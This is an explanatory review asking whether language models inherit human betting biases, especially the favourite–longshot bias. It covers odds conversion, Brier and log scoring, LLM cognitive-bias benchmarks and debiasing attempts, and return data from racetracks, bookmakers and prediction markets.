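# Do language models inherit the betting biases of the people who wrote their training text?

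## What does it mean for a language model to inherit a betting bias?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting a very large body of writing, piece by piece. People wrote most of that text, and people misjudge chances in ways that psychologists and economists have measured for decades. A model may therefore learn these misjudgements along with grammar and facts. *LLM economicus?* (2024), an early paper on the question, compared models with people on their aversion to unequal shares, risk and loss, and on their impatience for money.

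Betting suits the question well because every bet ends on a known date with a known result. *Anomalies*, a 1988 article by the economists Richard Thaler and William Ziemba, made this point by comparing racetracks with stock markets. A share has no final day on which its value becomes certain, so it is hard to prove that yesterday's price was wrong. Bookmakers and betting exchanges also leave a record of prices, so a researcher can compare the prices of many thousands of bets with how often those bets won.

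The human errors in that record have a known direction and a roughly known size. The best documented is the favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) return less per unit staked than bets on the most likely ones (favourites). The known direction helps distinguish an inherited bias from poor forecasting, which could err in either direction.

### From odds to chances

Decimal odds are the amount a winning bet returns per unit staked, including the stake. At odds of 1.80, a €10 bet returns €18 if it wins and nothing if it loses. If bookmakers took no profit, the odds would equal one divided by the chance of winning, so the chance would equal one divided by the odds. Whelan's *How to Calculate the Bookmaker's Profit Margin* accounts for profit by giving the odds as D = (1 − m)/p, where p is the bookmaker's estimate of the chance and m is the share of each stake that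 the bookmaker expects to keep.

Suppose a bookmaker offers odds on a football match of 1.80 for the home side, 3.60 for the draw and 4.80 for the away side. The inverses of these odds sum to 1.042, but the probabilities of the three results must sum to one because exactly one of them will happen. The excess of 0.042, or 4.2%, is the overround, the bookmaker's margin as it appears in the prices. Dividing each inverse by 1.042 removes the overround and gives the implied probabilities.

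| Result | Decimal odds | Inverse | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.80 | 0.556 | 53.3% |
| Draw | 3.60 | 0.278 | 26.7% |
| Away win | 4.80 | 0.208 | 20.0% |

The overround is slightly larger than the bookmaker's rate of profit. One divided by 1.042 is 0.96, so a bettor facing these odds expects 96 cents back on each euro, a loss of 4.0%. The difference is trivial here but grows with the margin. Whelan points out that when the inverse odds sum to 1.5, the loss is 33%, not 50%.

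Dividing the implied probabilities by their sum shrinks them all by the same proportion. This gives the right chances only if the bookmaker has spread the margin evenly over the three results, which bookmakers generally do not do. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, sorted the bets on 84,230 European football matches by implied probability. The least likely tenth lost 17% of the money staked, and the most likely tenth lost 2%. Dividing by the sum therefore still overstates the chances of longshots.

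Another correction, the power method, raises all the inverses to the same power, slightly above one, until they sum to one. This takes proportionally more off the small ones, and for this match it gives 54.2%, 26.3% and 19.5%. Shin's method assumes that bookmakers set the margin to protect themselves against bettors with inside information. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, tested these methods on 90,014 football matches and found evidence against the assumptions behind each of them. For example, odds should be less accurate where margins are thin if Shin's assumption is right, but they found no significant link between accuracy and margin. Their own method, which lowers every inverse by the same number of standard errors, did better for most of the five bookmakers they studied.

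In an ordinary match, the choice of correction method changes each estimate by less than a percentage point, but for a 50-to-1 outsider the difference can be a large part of the whole estimate. The choice also affects how researchers should judge a model. Proportionally corrected prices still contain some of the human error, so actual results are a safer standard for measuring the accuracy of a model's forecasts.

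Prices also don't reliably show what bettors think. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, built a theoretical market in which bettors are right on average but longshots are still overpriced, because bookmakers dislike the swings in profit that longshot bets bring. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit–Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, found that the public bet heavily on favourites across 1,139 Major League Baseball games, but detected no corresponding distortion in the prices. A language model that learned from prices might well make different errors from one that learned from fans' talk.

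### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events they put at 70% happen about 70% of the time. To check calibration, researchers group forecasts with similar probabilities and compare each group's average with the share of events that happened. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) applied this check to the prices of temperature contracts on Polymarket, an online market where people trade on whether an event will happen. Six hours before the day's peak temperature, contracts priced between 0.75 and 0.95 won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied.

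Forecasts can be too extreme (overconfidence) or too close to the middle (compression). Compressed forecasts overestimate the probability of unlikely events and underestimate the probability of likely ones.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. In a league where home sides win 45% of matches, a forecaster who gives the home side a 45% chance every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one match from another. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well forecasts distinguish between matches. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

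Practice varies more when there are three possible results. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes Brier's original version as running from 0 to 2, and many researchers now report half of it. If the home side wins, the implied probabilities for the football match score 0.33 on the original scale and 0.16 on the halved one.

A Brier score also needs to be compared with a baseline. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) put 3,000 settled Polymarket questions to six models. On the questions that settled from mid-2025 onwards, four versions of Anthropic's Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of "yes" scored 0.216, so the models' advantage was slim. Comparing them with 0.25, the score for always forecasting 50%, would overstate that advantage because "yes" and "no" were not equally common.

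Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If an event happens, the penalty is 1.61 after a forecast of 20%, 4.61 after 1%, and 6.91 after 0.1%. The penalty grows without limit as the forecast nears zero, whereas a squared error on a yes-or-no question cannot exceed one.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty only by stating what they really believe (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). For the Brier score, if an event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q.

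That formula also shows that the Brier score is poor at detecting errors on longshots. Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of winning and a forecaster puts it at 3%. The error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, too little to notice in an average. Yet someone who bet at the odds corresponding to 3% would lose two thirds of their stake on average. The same error adds about 0.009 to the expected log loss, which is better but still small. A model can therefore have a respectable average score despite a serious longshot bias, and the surest way to find the bias is to check calibration among the low forecasts alone.

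### Belief, preference and emotion

A bet on a horse with a 1% chance of winning, at decimal odds of 50, returns half the stake on average. Someone might place it for several reasons.

The bettor may have a bias in beliefs, which is a systematic error about how likely something is. For example, they may think the horse has at least a 2% chance of winning, which makes the bet look fair. Or they may have a bias in preferences, where they know the chance is 1% but give a small chance of a large prize more than 1% weight in the decision. This departs from expected-utility choice, the standard under which a person weights the value of each outcome by its chance. Or they may accept the chance and the arithmetic but bet as an emotional reaction, because the previous race went badly or because having a horse to cheer for makes the afternoon more fun.

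A taste for risk is similar to these but is not an error by the expected-utility standard. The difference between losing this bet and winning it is 50 stakes in money. A bettor who accepts that the chance of winning is 1% will still find the bet worthwhile if that difference is worth 100 times as much to them as keeping the stake. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, showed that misjudged chances and a love of risk can each fully explain the prices of simple bets on the winner. They also showed that the thrill of winning, or the bragging rights, affects those prices in the same way as a love of risk. No amount of data on such bets can therefore separate the explanations.

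Experiments on models make it easier to separate mistaken beliefs from preferences, because the researcher chooses the question. When a model is asked only for a probability, it has nothing to win or lose, so an error in its answer is an error of belief. To test preferences, the researcher states the chances and asks the model to choose between gambles. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) divides its questions to models into these two kinds. To test for behavior that accompanies emotion in people, such as raising the stake after a loss, a researcher has to let the model bet over repeated rounds. A model could behave this way without feeling anything, because gamblers have often described such behavior in print and a good predictor of their text would reproduce it.

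### How the training text could matter

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a vast body of text. One public collection of such text, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), 85.3% of which came from a general archive of web pages (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Instruction tuning on example requests and answers then turns this text predictor into an assistant. Next, reinforcement learning makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The reward can come from a separate model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, or from a rule that compares an answer with a known correct one (*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, 2025).

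A human bias could enter at several of these points, through the web pages, the example answers, or the preferences of the people who compared the pairs. Rewards for correct answers should counteract it wherever a correct answer exists, as with a football result. The pretraining text may also help counteract it, since such collections include academic papers, and academics have been writing about the favourite–longshot bias since 1949.

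### Three conditions for inheritance

Inheritance means that a model shows a human bias because that bias was present in the text it learned from. To establish it, researchers need evidence that:

1. the model errs in the same direction as people;
2. it does so when nobody shows it a human price;
3. the error changes when the training text changes.

Errors in the same direction as bettors' are the easiest evidence of inheritance to find, but also the weakest. A model that compresses its forecasts, pulling them all towards 50%, will rate outsiders too highly whether or not its training text covered racing.

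The condition about prices is there because a price is so useful to a forecaster. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes the market price as the most powerful single input for questions taken from prediction markets. When a model copies a biased price, its own judgement of the chance remains unknown. Leaving the price out of the request may not be enough, because human forecasts can also reach a model through its training data or a web search, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). They give the example of a question about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, on which people had been betting and explaining their reasoning in public since May 2023.

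Li and colleagues gave their models only the question, with no search, and separated questions that settled by the end of 2024 from those that settled on or after 30 June 2025. They used the same dates for every model, but they list training data that ended after June 2025 for three of the four Claude versions, so that data may include some of the later results. Setting a separate date for each model would only partly help, because Paleka and colleagues warn that developers' stated cutoff dates are unreliable and that a model's training may cover events from some months after them. Testing a model without web access on questions that opened after its release avoids the problem.

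A direct experiment would pretrain the same model on different collections of text and then give each version identical instruction tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this "costly and unrealistic" in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They instead fine-tuned two pretrained models on each of two sets of instruction data and checked whether the biases followed the pretrained model or the instruction data.

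To test this directly for betting, researchers would remove tipsters' columns, forum threads and price tables from the training text, or add more of them, and measure the model's longshot error each time. If the error shrank when the betting text was removed, that would be strong evidence that the model inherited it from bettors. If the error remained, the model could still have learned it from the rest of the text, because people also misjudge small chances when they write about illness and air travel.

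## What have general tests of cognitive bias in language models found?

Most research on human-like errors in language models uses psychology puzzles and business vignettes, not bets. These tests help assess whether a model errs in the same direction as people, which is the first condition for inheritance.

### Scoring a pair of prompts

The usual method comes from experimental psychology. Researchers write two versions of a question, a treatment that includes an element that should not affect the answer and a control that omits it. They give both versions to the same model in separate conversations and count any systematic difference between the answers as a bias.

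Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) used this method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* to build 30,000 tests of 30 biases, set in 200 management scenarios. Some test for anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen pulls their estimate towards it. In one, the model plays a marketing manager who must set a budget for promoting a new service on social media. The control version offers eleven levels, from 0% to 100%. In the treatment version, the model must first say whether it intends to allocate more than 87%, and then choose from the same eleven levels. A program picked the number 87, so it carries no information about the right budget.

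The score for each pair runs from −1 to 1. Its most common form is k(a₁ − a₂)/max(a₁, a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of the options chosen in the control and the treatment. The researchers set k to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means the model shifted in the same direction as people. If a model moves from option 4 to option 8 on a test where people also move up, k is −1 and the score is 0.5. Dividing by the larger answer makes the scale uneven, since a move from option 1 to option 2 scores 0.5 but a move from 10 to 11 scores only 0.09.

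All 20 models in the study showed some of the biases, and most of the average scores were positive. The average was 0.39 for anchoring, 0.33 for loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) and 0.41 for framing (changing an answer when the same facts are described differently). Two biases had strongly negative averages, including the disposition effect (selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen). Scores also differed widely between models. On loss aversion, GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.01.

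Some of these scores may reflect good judgement rather than bias. In the loss-aversion test, the model chooses between a sure gain and a coin flip that either pays a multiple of that gain or loses an amount equal to it. In the published design, the multiple only has to be more than two, but the flip is worth more than the sure gain on average only if the multiple is more than three. With a sure gain of $100 and a multiple of 2.5, the flip is worth (250 − 100)/2 = $75, so a model that turns it down has taken the better option.

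Noise can also look like bias. Malberg and colleagues included a program that chose its answers at random, and its average score was about zero. When they averaged the sizes of the scores and ignored their signs, the program scored 0.54, higher than any of the models. A large shift is therefore evidence of a human-like bias only if it is consistently in the same direction.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey, *The Bias is in the Details*, which covered 45 models, eight biases and more than 2.8 million answers. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of the answers were consistent with a bias. Such a wide range suggests that it is better to ask about each bias separately than to ask whether language models are biased in general.

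### Beliefs and preferences

*Behavioral Economics of AI*, by the business-school researchers Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin, separates preferences from beliefs, which is the most useful division for a study of betting. They put six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs to twelve models. These were a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked every question 100 times and classified the answers as rational, human-like (the error that most people make) or other.

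In the first part of one preference question, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second part, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people nevertheless take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made the same choices all 100 times, while Llama 3 70B took the certain amount in both parts every time.

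The researchers counted only that last pattern as rational. Someone who likes risk could gamble in both parts without being inconsistent, but their answers would count as "other".

The belief questions have correct answers. They cover errors such as ignoring the size of a sample, ignoring how common something is to begin with (base-rate neglect), and expecting a run of independent outcomes to reverse (the gambler's fallacy). The four large models did much better on these:

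| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

The smaller and older models answered differently. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, gave mostly human-like answers to three of the preference questions, and the older Claude 2 did so on only one. On beliefs, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash was mostly rational on five questions and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Across all four developers, the share of rational answers was 23 percentage points lower on preferences for the large newer models than for the older ones, and 41 points higher on beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made the preferences more human-like, but they did not test this.

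The preference question most relevant to longshots tests probability weighting, the tendency to give small chances too much weight. None of the four large models ever gave the human-like answer. GPT-4 gave the rational answer 92 times out of 100, and the other three mostly gave answers that were neither rational nor human-like. All four also avoided the gambler's fallacy every time. The finding that larger models have more human-like preferences is based on six questions, and it doesn't hold for the one on probability weighting.

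Bini and colleagues also gave two longer tasks to the six models that could read charts. The first tested whether the models read too much into recent values. Each model saw a chart of 40 values and forecast the next two, then saw one more value and forecast again, for five rounds. Every value in the series was a fixed fraction of the one before plus a random shock. If the fraction is zero, past values don't help with forecasting, and if it is one, the best forecast is the latest value. The researchers worked out from each model's forecasts what fraction it had in effect assumed.

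People tend to overestimate how persistent a series is, especially when its true persistence is low, much as a bettor might expect a team's recent form to last longer than it does. The smaller models made this error even when forecasting one step ahead. The large models were close to the truth one step ahead but overestimated persistence five steps ahead. Telling them what kind of process produced the series made their one-step forecasts worse, although the same information makes no difference to people.

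In the second task, the models saw the price charts of 1,000 shares and decided how much of 1,000 units of money to invest in each. Human investors put more into shares whose good days stand out on the chart. Compared with the smaller models, the large ones shifted towards this pattern, though for GPT-4 the difference could be chance. But when the effects in the study's regression are added up, the link between eye-catching returns and investment is positive only for Claude 3 Opus. It is close to zero for GPT-4 and negative for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

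### Attempts to correct the biases

Bini and colleagues found that telling models what role to adopt changed their share of rational answers by only a few percentage points, which suggests that role alone does not explain their biases. Telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow expected-utility theory raised the share by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. Telling them to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered it by 3.9 points on preferences and had no clear effect on beliefs.

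A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no further improvement. A summary of the best-known human errors, with a warning to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29 points on the three questions where the researchers tried it. This result suggests that describing betting errors in a prompt to help a model avoid them could backfire.

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to correct biases both inside the model and through the prompt. They first measured four kinds of bias in three models, using Malberg and colleagues' tests for judgement bias and other published tests for the rest.

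| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement: average shift on a scale of 0 to 100 | −4.3 | −7.7 | −2.7 |
| Comparing two items: choices that changed with their order | 30% | 56% | 66% |
| Ambiguous questions about social groups: correct answers | 90.6% | 89.6% | 83.3% |
| Survey questions: choice of the first option (36.8% by chance) | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.6% |

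The high rate of first choices on the survey questions shows how much a test's layout can affect its results. A researcher who always listed the favourite first might conclude that a model is biased towards favourites when it is only picking the first option. A debiasing instruction largely fixed this problem, raising the measure of independence from order by 40.5 percentage points, but it lowered accuracy on the judgement tests by 4.4 points.

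The internal correction changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Huang and colleagues recorded the activations of Llama and Qwen on prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and on matching prompts that discouraged it. They treated the average difference between the two sets of activations as the direction of the bias, and subtracted a multiple of it from the model's activations while it answered. This cut the share of biased answers by 26–32%. Llama's scores on 25 other benchmarks fell by less than a point on average, but Qwen's fell by 19 points when they corrected its judgement biases.

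In a control experiment, subtracting random directions also reduced bias, and the calculated directions did only 1.6% better. Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with locating the bias. Any sufficiently strong disturbance might have made the models less responsive to the biasing element.

### Reasoning or recall?

Early studies used the textbook puzzles themselves. In 2023, Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3 made several human-like errors, including the conjunction fallacy, which means rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. That same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, takes this as an early sign that training a model to be an assistant changes its biases.

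The newer models may have recognised the puzzles. Psychologists have published them many times, usually with the answers and an explanation of why people get them wrong. This can also happen with personality questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models could recall the questions, understand the scoring and adjust their answers to reach a chosen score.

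Rewording a well-known puzzle can show whether a model is reasoning or recalling the answer. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, 50 standard probability exercises and 20 with counterintuitive answers. Average accuracy was 96% on the standard exercises and 59% on the counterintuitive ones, where the best model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reached 84%. The models were almost perfect on most of the famous paradoxes in their original wording, but accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers changed the story and kept the mathematics the same.

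In their version of the Monty Hall problem, the usual answer, to switch doors, is wrong. Three doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable golden sheep, and the contestant wants the golden sheep. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who knows where the car is but cannot tell the sheep apart, opens one of the other doors to show a sheep. It turns out to be the ordinary one. The contestant can then keep the first door or switch.

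If the first door hides the golden sheep, the host is certain to show the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host shows the ordinary sheep half the time. If it hides the ordinary sheep, the host cannot show it. The three cases were equally likely at the start, so the golden sheep is now twice as likely as the car to be behind the first door, and a contestant who wants the golden sheep should stay. Several models gave the textbook answer, which is to switch. On the original puzzle, people mistakenly stay when they should switch, so these models were misapplying the published correction to the human bias rather than copying the bias itself.

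The drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of recall, because a disguised puzzle may also be harder to read and, as Avena and colleagues note, some of the stronger models recognised the originals anyway. But tests of less famous rules of probability provide similar evidence. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that five recent models violated the conjunction rule in 0% to 10% of cases, with no violations by Claude Opus 4.6. The same models broke another rule, that a probability should move steadily in one direction as its cause gets stronger, in 28–33% of cases.

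Other results suggest that recognition matters less. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) had models play the participants in classic experiments and scored how closely the results matched those of real people. Paraphrasing the materials or removing identifying details changed the scores by at most 5.2 percentage points. In an experiment on trust, the models usually recognised the study but still failed to behave like its participants. However, these results are about how well models imitate people, and a model that imitates people poorly could still remember the right answer to a puzzle.

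*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports more mixed results from 41,904 trials of seven classic experiments. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, and one never appeared. A single sentence giving the model a persona could remove or reverse an effect. An effect that depends on naming the experiment looks more like the model reproducing a known result than a bias that would carry over to a football forecast.

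Suggested answers can also sway models. When Avena and colleagues presented a wrong answer as the user's opinion, accuracy fell by 11%. When they supported the wrong answer with an argument written by another model, it fell by 34%. A confident tip might mislead a model's forecast in the same way, regardless of what the model learned in training.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are now old. Bini and colleagues tested twelve models dating from 2022 to 2024, and Huang and colleagues tested three from 2024. Two studies from late 2026 provide more recent evidence, though one supports stronger conclusions than the other.

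Kraishan ran 30 of Malberg and colleagues' tests, five for each of six biases, on seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anchoring was again in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16. The other five biases had negative average scores, opposite to the human direction. Framing, which averaged 0.41 in the original study, averaged −0.34. Kraishan suggests that training may have pushed the models past neutrality.

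The scoring could also explain the reversal. As printed, Malberg and colleagues' formula subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, while Kraishan's subtracts in the opposite order. Kraishan reports using the value of k that the benchmark specifies. Unless something else in the calculation allowed for the change of order, a human-like shift would come out negative. Anchoring could be an exception, because the benchmark's full formula can measure answers by their distance from a reference point. Until someone recalculates the scores from the published data, the reversal is weak evidence that newer models have lost or overcorrected human biases.

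Another of Kraishan's results is more reliable because it depends on the size of the shifts, not their sign. Models that reason at length before answering were no less biased than similar models that do not. The shifts also did not reliably shrink as a model produced more reasoning, at least up to the few thousand tokens that Kraishan observed. Asking the models to restate the numbers in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five tests, but five tests are too few to rule out chance.

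In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and wrote many of the questions from scratch. The base-rate questions gave the share of cases with some property and the accuracy of a test for it. Suppose 1% of cases have the property, and the test is positive for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 cases, there are 90 true positives and 990 false positives, so a case that tests positive has only an 8.3% chance of having the property. People often give a much higher figure because they neglect the 1%.

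The models made almost no errors on these questions. The scenarios were new, so the models cannot have memorised them, although they may well have learned the method from textbooks. The neat layout of the numbers probably helped. When Jhang gave a few smaller models similar problems written in prose, GPT-4o mini's answers were off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3 8B's by 30, on only four problems each. Jhang did not test the newest models on the prose versions.

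To test anchoring, Jhang told the models that a random-number generator had produced the anchor number, so they had no reason to treat it as a hint. On a scale from 0 (the anchor had no effect) to 1 (estimates moved as far as the anchor did), Qwen3 8B scored about 0.95. Estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved very little. However, GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, so it did not have to rely on the anchor. Anchors may have more effect on questions that nobody can yet answer.

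The conjunction fallacy has also become rarer. Jhang cites a comparison by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-5 committed the fallacy in 18.8% of its judgements and people did so in 58.5%. In Jhang's own tests, models on average rated a combined statement 2–3 percentage points higher, relative to its less likely part, when they rated the statements in separate conversations than when they rated them together. Small inconsistencies therefore remain when a model has no access to its other answers, as in most forecasting experiments.

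### From puzzles to bets

Recent models are good at calculating with probabilities they are given. A bettor's main task is to estimate probabilities that nobody provides and no textbook formula contains, such as an outsider's chance of winning. A model could therefore answer every base-rate question correctly and still overestimate outsiders' chances.

Betting also provides questions whose answers nobody could have written down in advance, which matters a good deal for forecasts. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that models were more accurate, by up to 0.26, on events from before the end of their training data. Counting only later events cut the gap between large hosted models and models that run on a local computer from 35.8% to 8.9%, so the large models' lead came mostly from knowing what had happened.

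The betting price also gives researchers a human benchmark for the same event, whereas the benchmark in a vignette study usually comes from people who answered a similar question years earlier.

Researchers have less control with real matches than with vignettes. In a vignette, the researcher can change one number and leave everything else alone. Real matches differ in many ways at once, and a forecast may be wrong because the model had not heard about an injury. The true chance of each outcome is also unknown, and a single result is weak evidence of it. Among 100 independent outsiders that each have a 1% chance of winning, three or more will win about 8% of the time. A forecaster who rated them all at 3% could easily look well calibrated, so a test for longshot bias needs many more than 100 events.

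## Why do bettors lose more on longshots than on favourites?

The first evidence came in 1949, when Richard Griffith compared the odds on horses at American racetracks with how often they won. Whelan reports that horses at short odds won about as often as their odds implied, but horses at long odds won less often than theirs implied. Economists have since proposed many explanations, and only some involve a mistake that a bettor could put into words.

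### The size of the bias

American tracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which all the stakes go into a pool, the track takes a cut and the winning bettors share the rest. The odds therefore depend only on how much money is bet on each horse. In *Parallax and Tax*, Green, Lee and Rothschild (2019) studied 238,297 starts at 30 tracks between 2016 and 2018. A dollar bet returned an average of 85 cents on horses at 1/1 (2.0 in decimal odds), 63 cents at 30/1 and 53 cents at 50/1.

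The tracks kept an average of 17 cents of each dollar bet, so bets on every horse would have returned about 83 cents on the dollar if the odds had matched the horses' chances of winning. Bets on 50/1 horses returned only 53 cents, which means those horses won about 1.0% of the time instead of the roughly 1.6% their odds implied.

Bookmakers' odds often show the same pattern, as in the European football matches that Hegarty and Whelan studied. In 56,004 professional tennis matches, Whelan found that bettors' losses grew as a player's chance of winning fell, and grew fastest for extreme outsiders.

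Prediction markets have neither a bookmaker nor a pool. On Kalshi, an American exchange, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 5 cents implies a 5% chance. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) covers 313,972 Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made small gains. The bias appeared in heavily and lightly traded contracts and in large and small trades, though it was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

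A small error in a low price produces a large percentage loss. If 5-cent contracts win 3% of the time, their buyers lose 40%. The people on the other side pay 95 cents, win 97% of the time and gain only 2%. The two returns average a 19% loss, although the traders have only passed money between themselves. This is why the average Kalshi contract could lose about 20% before fees.

The choice of average matters even more on Polymarket. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and calculated what each would have returned if held until the result. With all the money pooled, longshots lost 19.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. Longshots lost 6.3% when every contract had equal weight and gained 4.1% when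 every event had equal weight.

An event on Polymarket is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose one event has nine contracts on which longshot buyers lose 10%, and another has a single contract on which they gain 20%. The average over the ten contracts is a loss of 7%, but the average over the two events is a gain of 5%. On Polymarket, longshots did tend to do worse in events with many contracts and in those that attracted the most longshot money. The gain also depends on counting only contracts below 10 cents as longshots. When the researchers raised the limit to 20 cents, the average over events was a loss too.

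| Market | Return on favourites | Return on longshots |
|---|---|---|
| US racetracks (1/1 and 30/1) | −15% | −37% |
| European football (most and least likely tenths) | −2% | −17% |
| Kalshi (above 50 cents; 10 cents or less) | small gain | loss of over 60% |
| Polymarket (90 cents or more; below 10 cents), money pooled | +0.8% | −19.3% |
| Polymarket, contracts weighted equally | +0.3% | −6.3% |
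| Polymarket, events weighted equally | +0.4% | +4.1% |

Someone testing a model usually asks about one contract at a time and counts each answer once. The most natural human figure to compare with the model's results is therefore the one that weights all contracts equally, which is much smaller than the headline loss of 19.3%.

### Markets where it vanishes or reverses

Polymarket's sports contracts show no favourite–longshot bias. With contracts weighted equally, bets on longshots in sports gained 2.4%, which could be chance, and bets on favourites lost 0.2%. In the same calculation, bets on longshots lost 14.8% in cryptocurrency markets and 16.3% in politics.

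Sports prices on Kalshi are also accurate for much of a game. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey. Between four hours and half an hour before trading closed, teams won about as often as their prices implied. In the last ten minutes, the usual bias appeared and longshots were badly overpriced. Ice hockey teams priced between 10 and 40 cents almost never won.

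Green and colleagues found little or no favourite-longshot bias at several American racetracks, and they cite earlier studies that found none in Hong Kong, Japan or New Zealand.

Moshrefi notes that earlier studies of baseball and ice hockey found a reverse bias in bookmakers' odds, with bets on favourites doing worse than bets on outsiders. A large study of basketball and American football found the ordinary bias, so Green and colleagues are too broad in describing the reverse bias as the general rule in American team sports.

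These exceptions limit where researchers can test a language model for a human bias. A model that overrates longshots in horse racing, tennis or European football errs in the same direction as the betting market. In baseball and ice hockey, bettors' errors have no consistent direction, so a model's error in either direction could be mistaken for an inherited one.

### A taste for risk

Bettors may know that longshots are poor value and bet on them anyway because they like a small chance of a large win. Green and colleagues fitted a model of this preference to their racetrack data. In the fitted model, a bettor is indifferent between $100 for certain and an even chance of $123 or nothing, although that gamble is worth only $61.50 on average. Even a preference this strong does not explain why people bet on favourites. At odds of 1/1, the modelled bettor would accept an average loss of about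 3 cents per dollar bet, but the actual loss was 15 cents.

Better evidence comes from comparing two kinds of bet on the same game. A moneyline bet is on who wins, so the underdog pays more. In a spread bet, the bookmaker gives the underdog a head start in points that makes both sides about equally likely to win the bet, and both pay the same. *What Can Betting Markets Tell Us About Investor Preferences and Beliefs?* (Moskowitz and Vasudevan, 2020) compared the two in 36,609 basketball and American football games. Underdogs were worse value than favourites on the moneyline, but not on the spread.

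If bettors had overrated weak teams, underdogs should have been poor value in both kinds of bet. Moskowitz and Vasudevan conclude that the market judged the teams correctly and that bettors paid extra for the chance of a large payout. They also found that disagreement about the teams could produce the pattern of returns, but could not explain why the most extreme underdogs attracted a much larger share of bets than moderate ones.

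However, a bettor could correctly expect a team to lose by ten points and still overestimate how often such teams win. The comparison therefore rules out a mistaken belief about how good the teams are, but not about how often much weaker teams win.

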